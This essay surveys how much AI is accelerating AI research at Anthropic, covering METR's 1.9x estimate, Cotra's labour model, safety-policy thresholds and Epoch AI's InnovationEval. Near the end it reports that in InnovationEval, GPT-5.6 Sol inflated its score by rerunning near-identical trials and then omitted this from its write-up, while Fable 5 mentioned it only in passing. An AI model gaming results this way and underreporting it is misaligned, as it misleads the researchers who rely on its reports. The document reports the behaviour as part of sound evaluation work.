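Staff estimates are closer to what matters, but METR's first trial showed how wrong they can be. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because of how Anthropic framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes another problem with staff estimates. Someone who used to make one chart and now has AI make ten may report saving the time it would have taken to make the other nine, though nobody would have paid for those charts before.

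Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic wants to track how much of its research AI performs. The goal is to detect a shift from AI that "collaborates" with researchers to AI that "leads" by making the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. AI's share of the research measures autonomy better than its share of the code does, but it doesn't measure speed, since a company could let AI lead its research and make slower progress.

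METR measured the rate of progress more directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

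Much of the estimate depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An outsider with access only to the released models could reasonably see steady progress with one jump, at Mythos Preview.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). This estimate is much less certain than the acceleration itself, and the public can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found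 most informative.

The finding also applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR warns that progress on messier tasks may not have accelerated, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. GDPval, the maintainers' reviews and the trials all suggest that test scores predict performance least well on these messier tasks.

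**From progress back to labour.** Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reverses the reasoning from the engineer's project to estimate how much labour must increase for total progress to double. If training compute accounts for half of all progress and keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast. If it accounts for a third, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. If labour and experimental computation are equally important, labour must increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra arrives at roughly 10 times for today, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

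The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has measured the relative weights of labour and computation well, and the model could fit a wide range of staff estimates. To improve methods three times as fast, labour has to increase ninefold if the two have equal weight, about fivefold if labour has two-thirds of the weight, and 27-fold if it has one-third. A more reliable conclusion from the model is that doubling the rate of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed.

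The exact rate matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, which applies if AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. An estimate of 1.9 with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 is too imprecise to show whether the company has crossed that threshold. Cotra thinks it has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

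**Research without people.** Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether AI can complete a research project alone. An agent gets 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access to invent a post-training method that beats a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compares the agent's improvement with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-developed method too recent for the agent to have seen.

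Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Part of its gain also came from repeating nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance. Excluding that part and comparing at equal running time reduces the figure to 15%. Both models had recognised that such repetition would inflate their results, but in their write-ups Fable 5 mentioned it only in passing and Sol didn't mention it.

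A lack of ideas was only part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but scored below the original. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper.

InnovationEval covers one research problem and a handful of models, so another problem could give a different result. Its result doesn't conflict with METR's estimate, because a company can double its rate of progress while people still choose the projects and discard the misleading results. The same model can also seem much more or less capable depending on how much of the job the test includes. In an internal test with a clear target, Mythos Preview made a piece of research code run 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it about 4 times as fast. InnovationEval's agents had to find the improvement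 themselves, and Epoch AI's researchers had to check every claim before they could tell that little of the claimed improvement was real.
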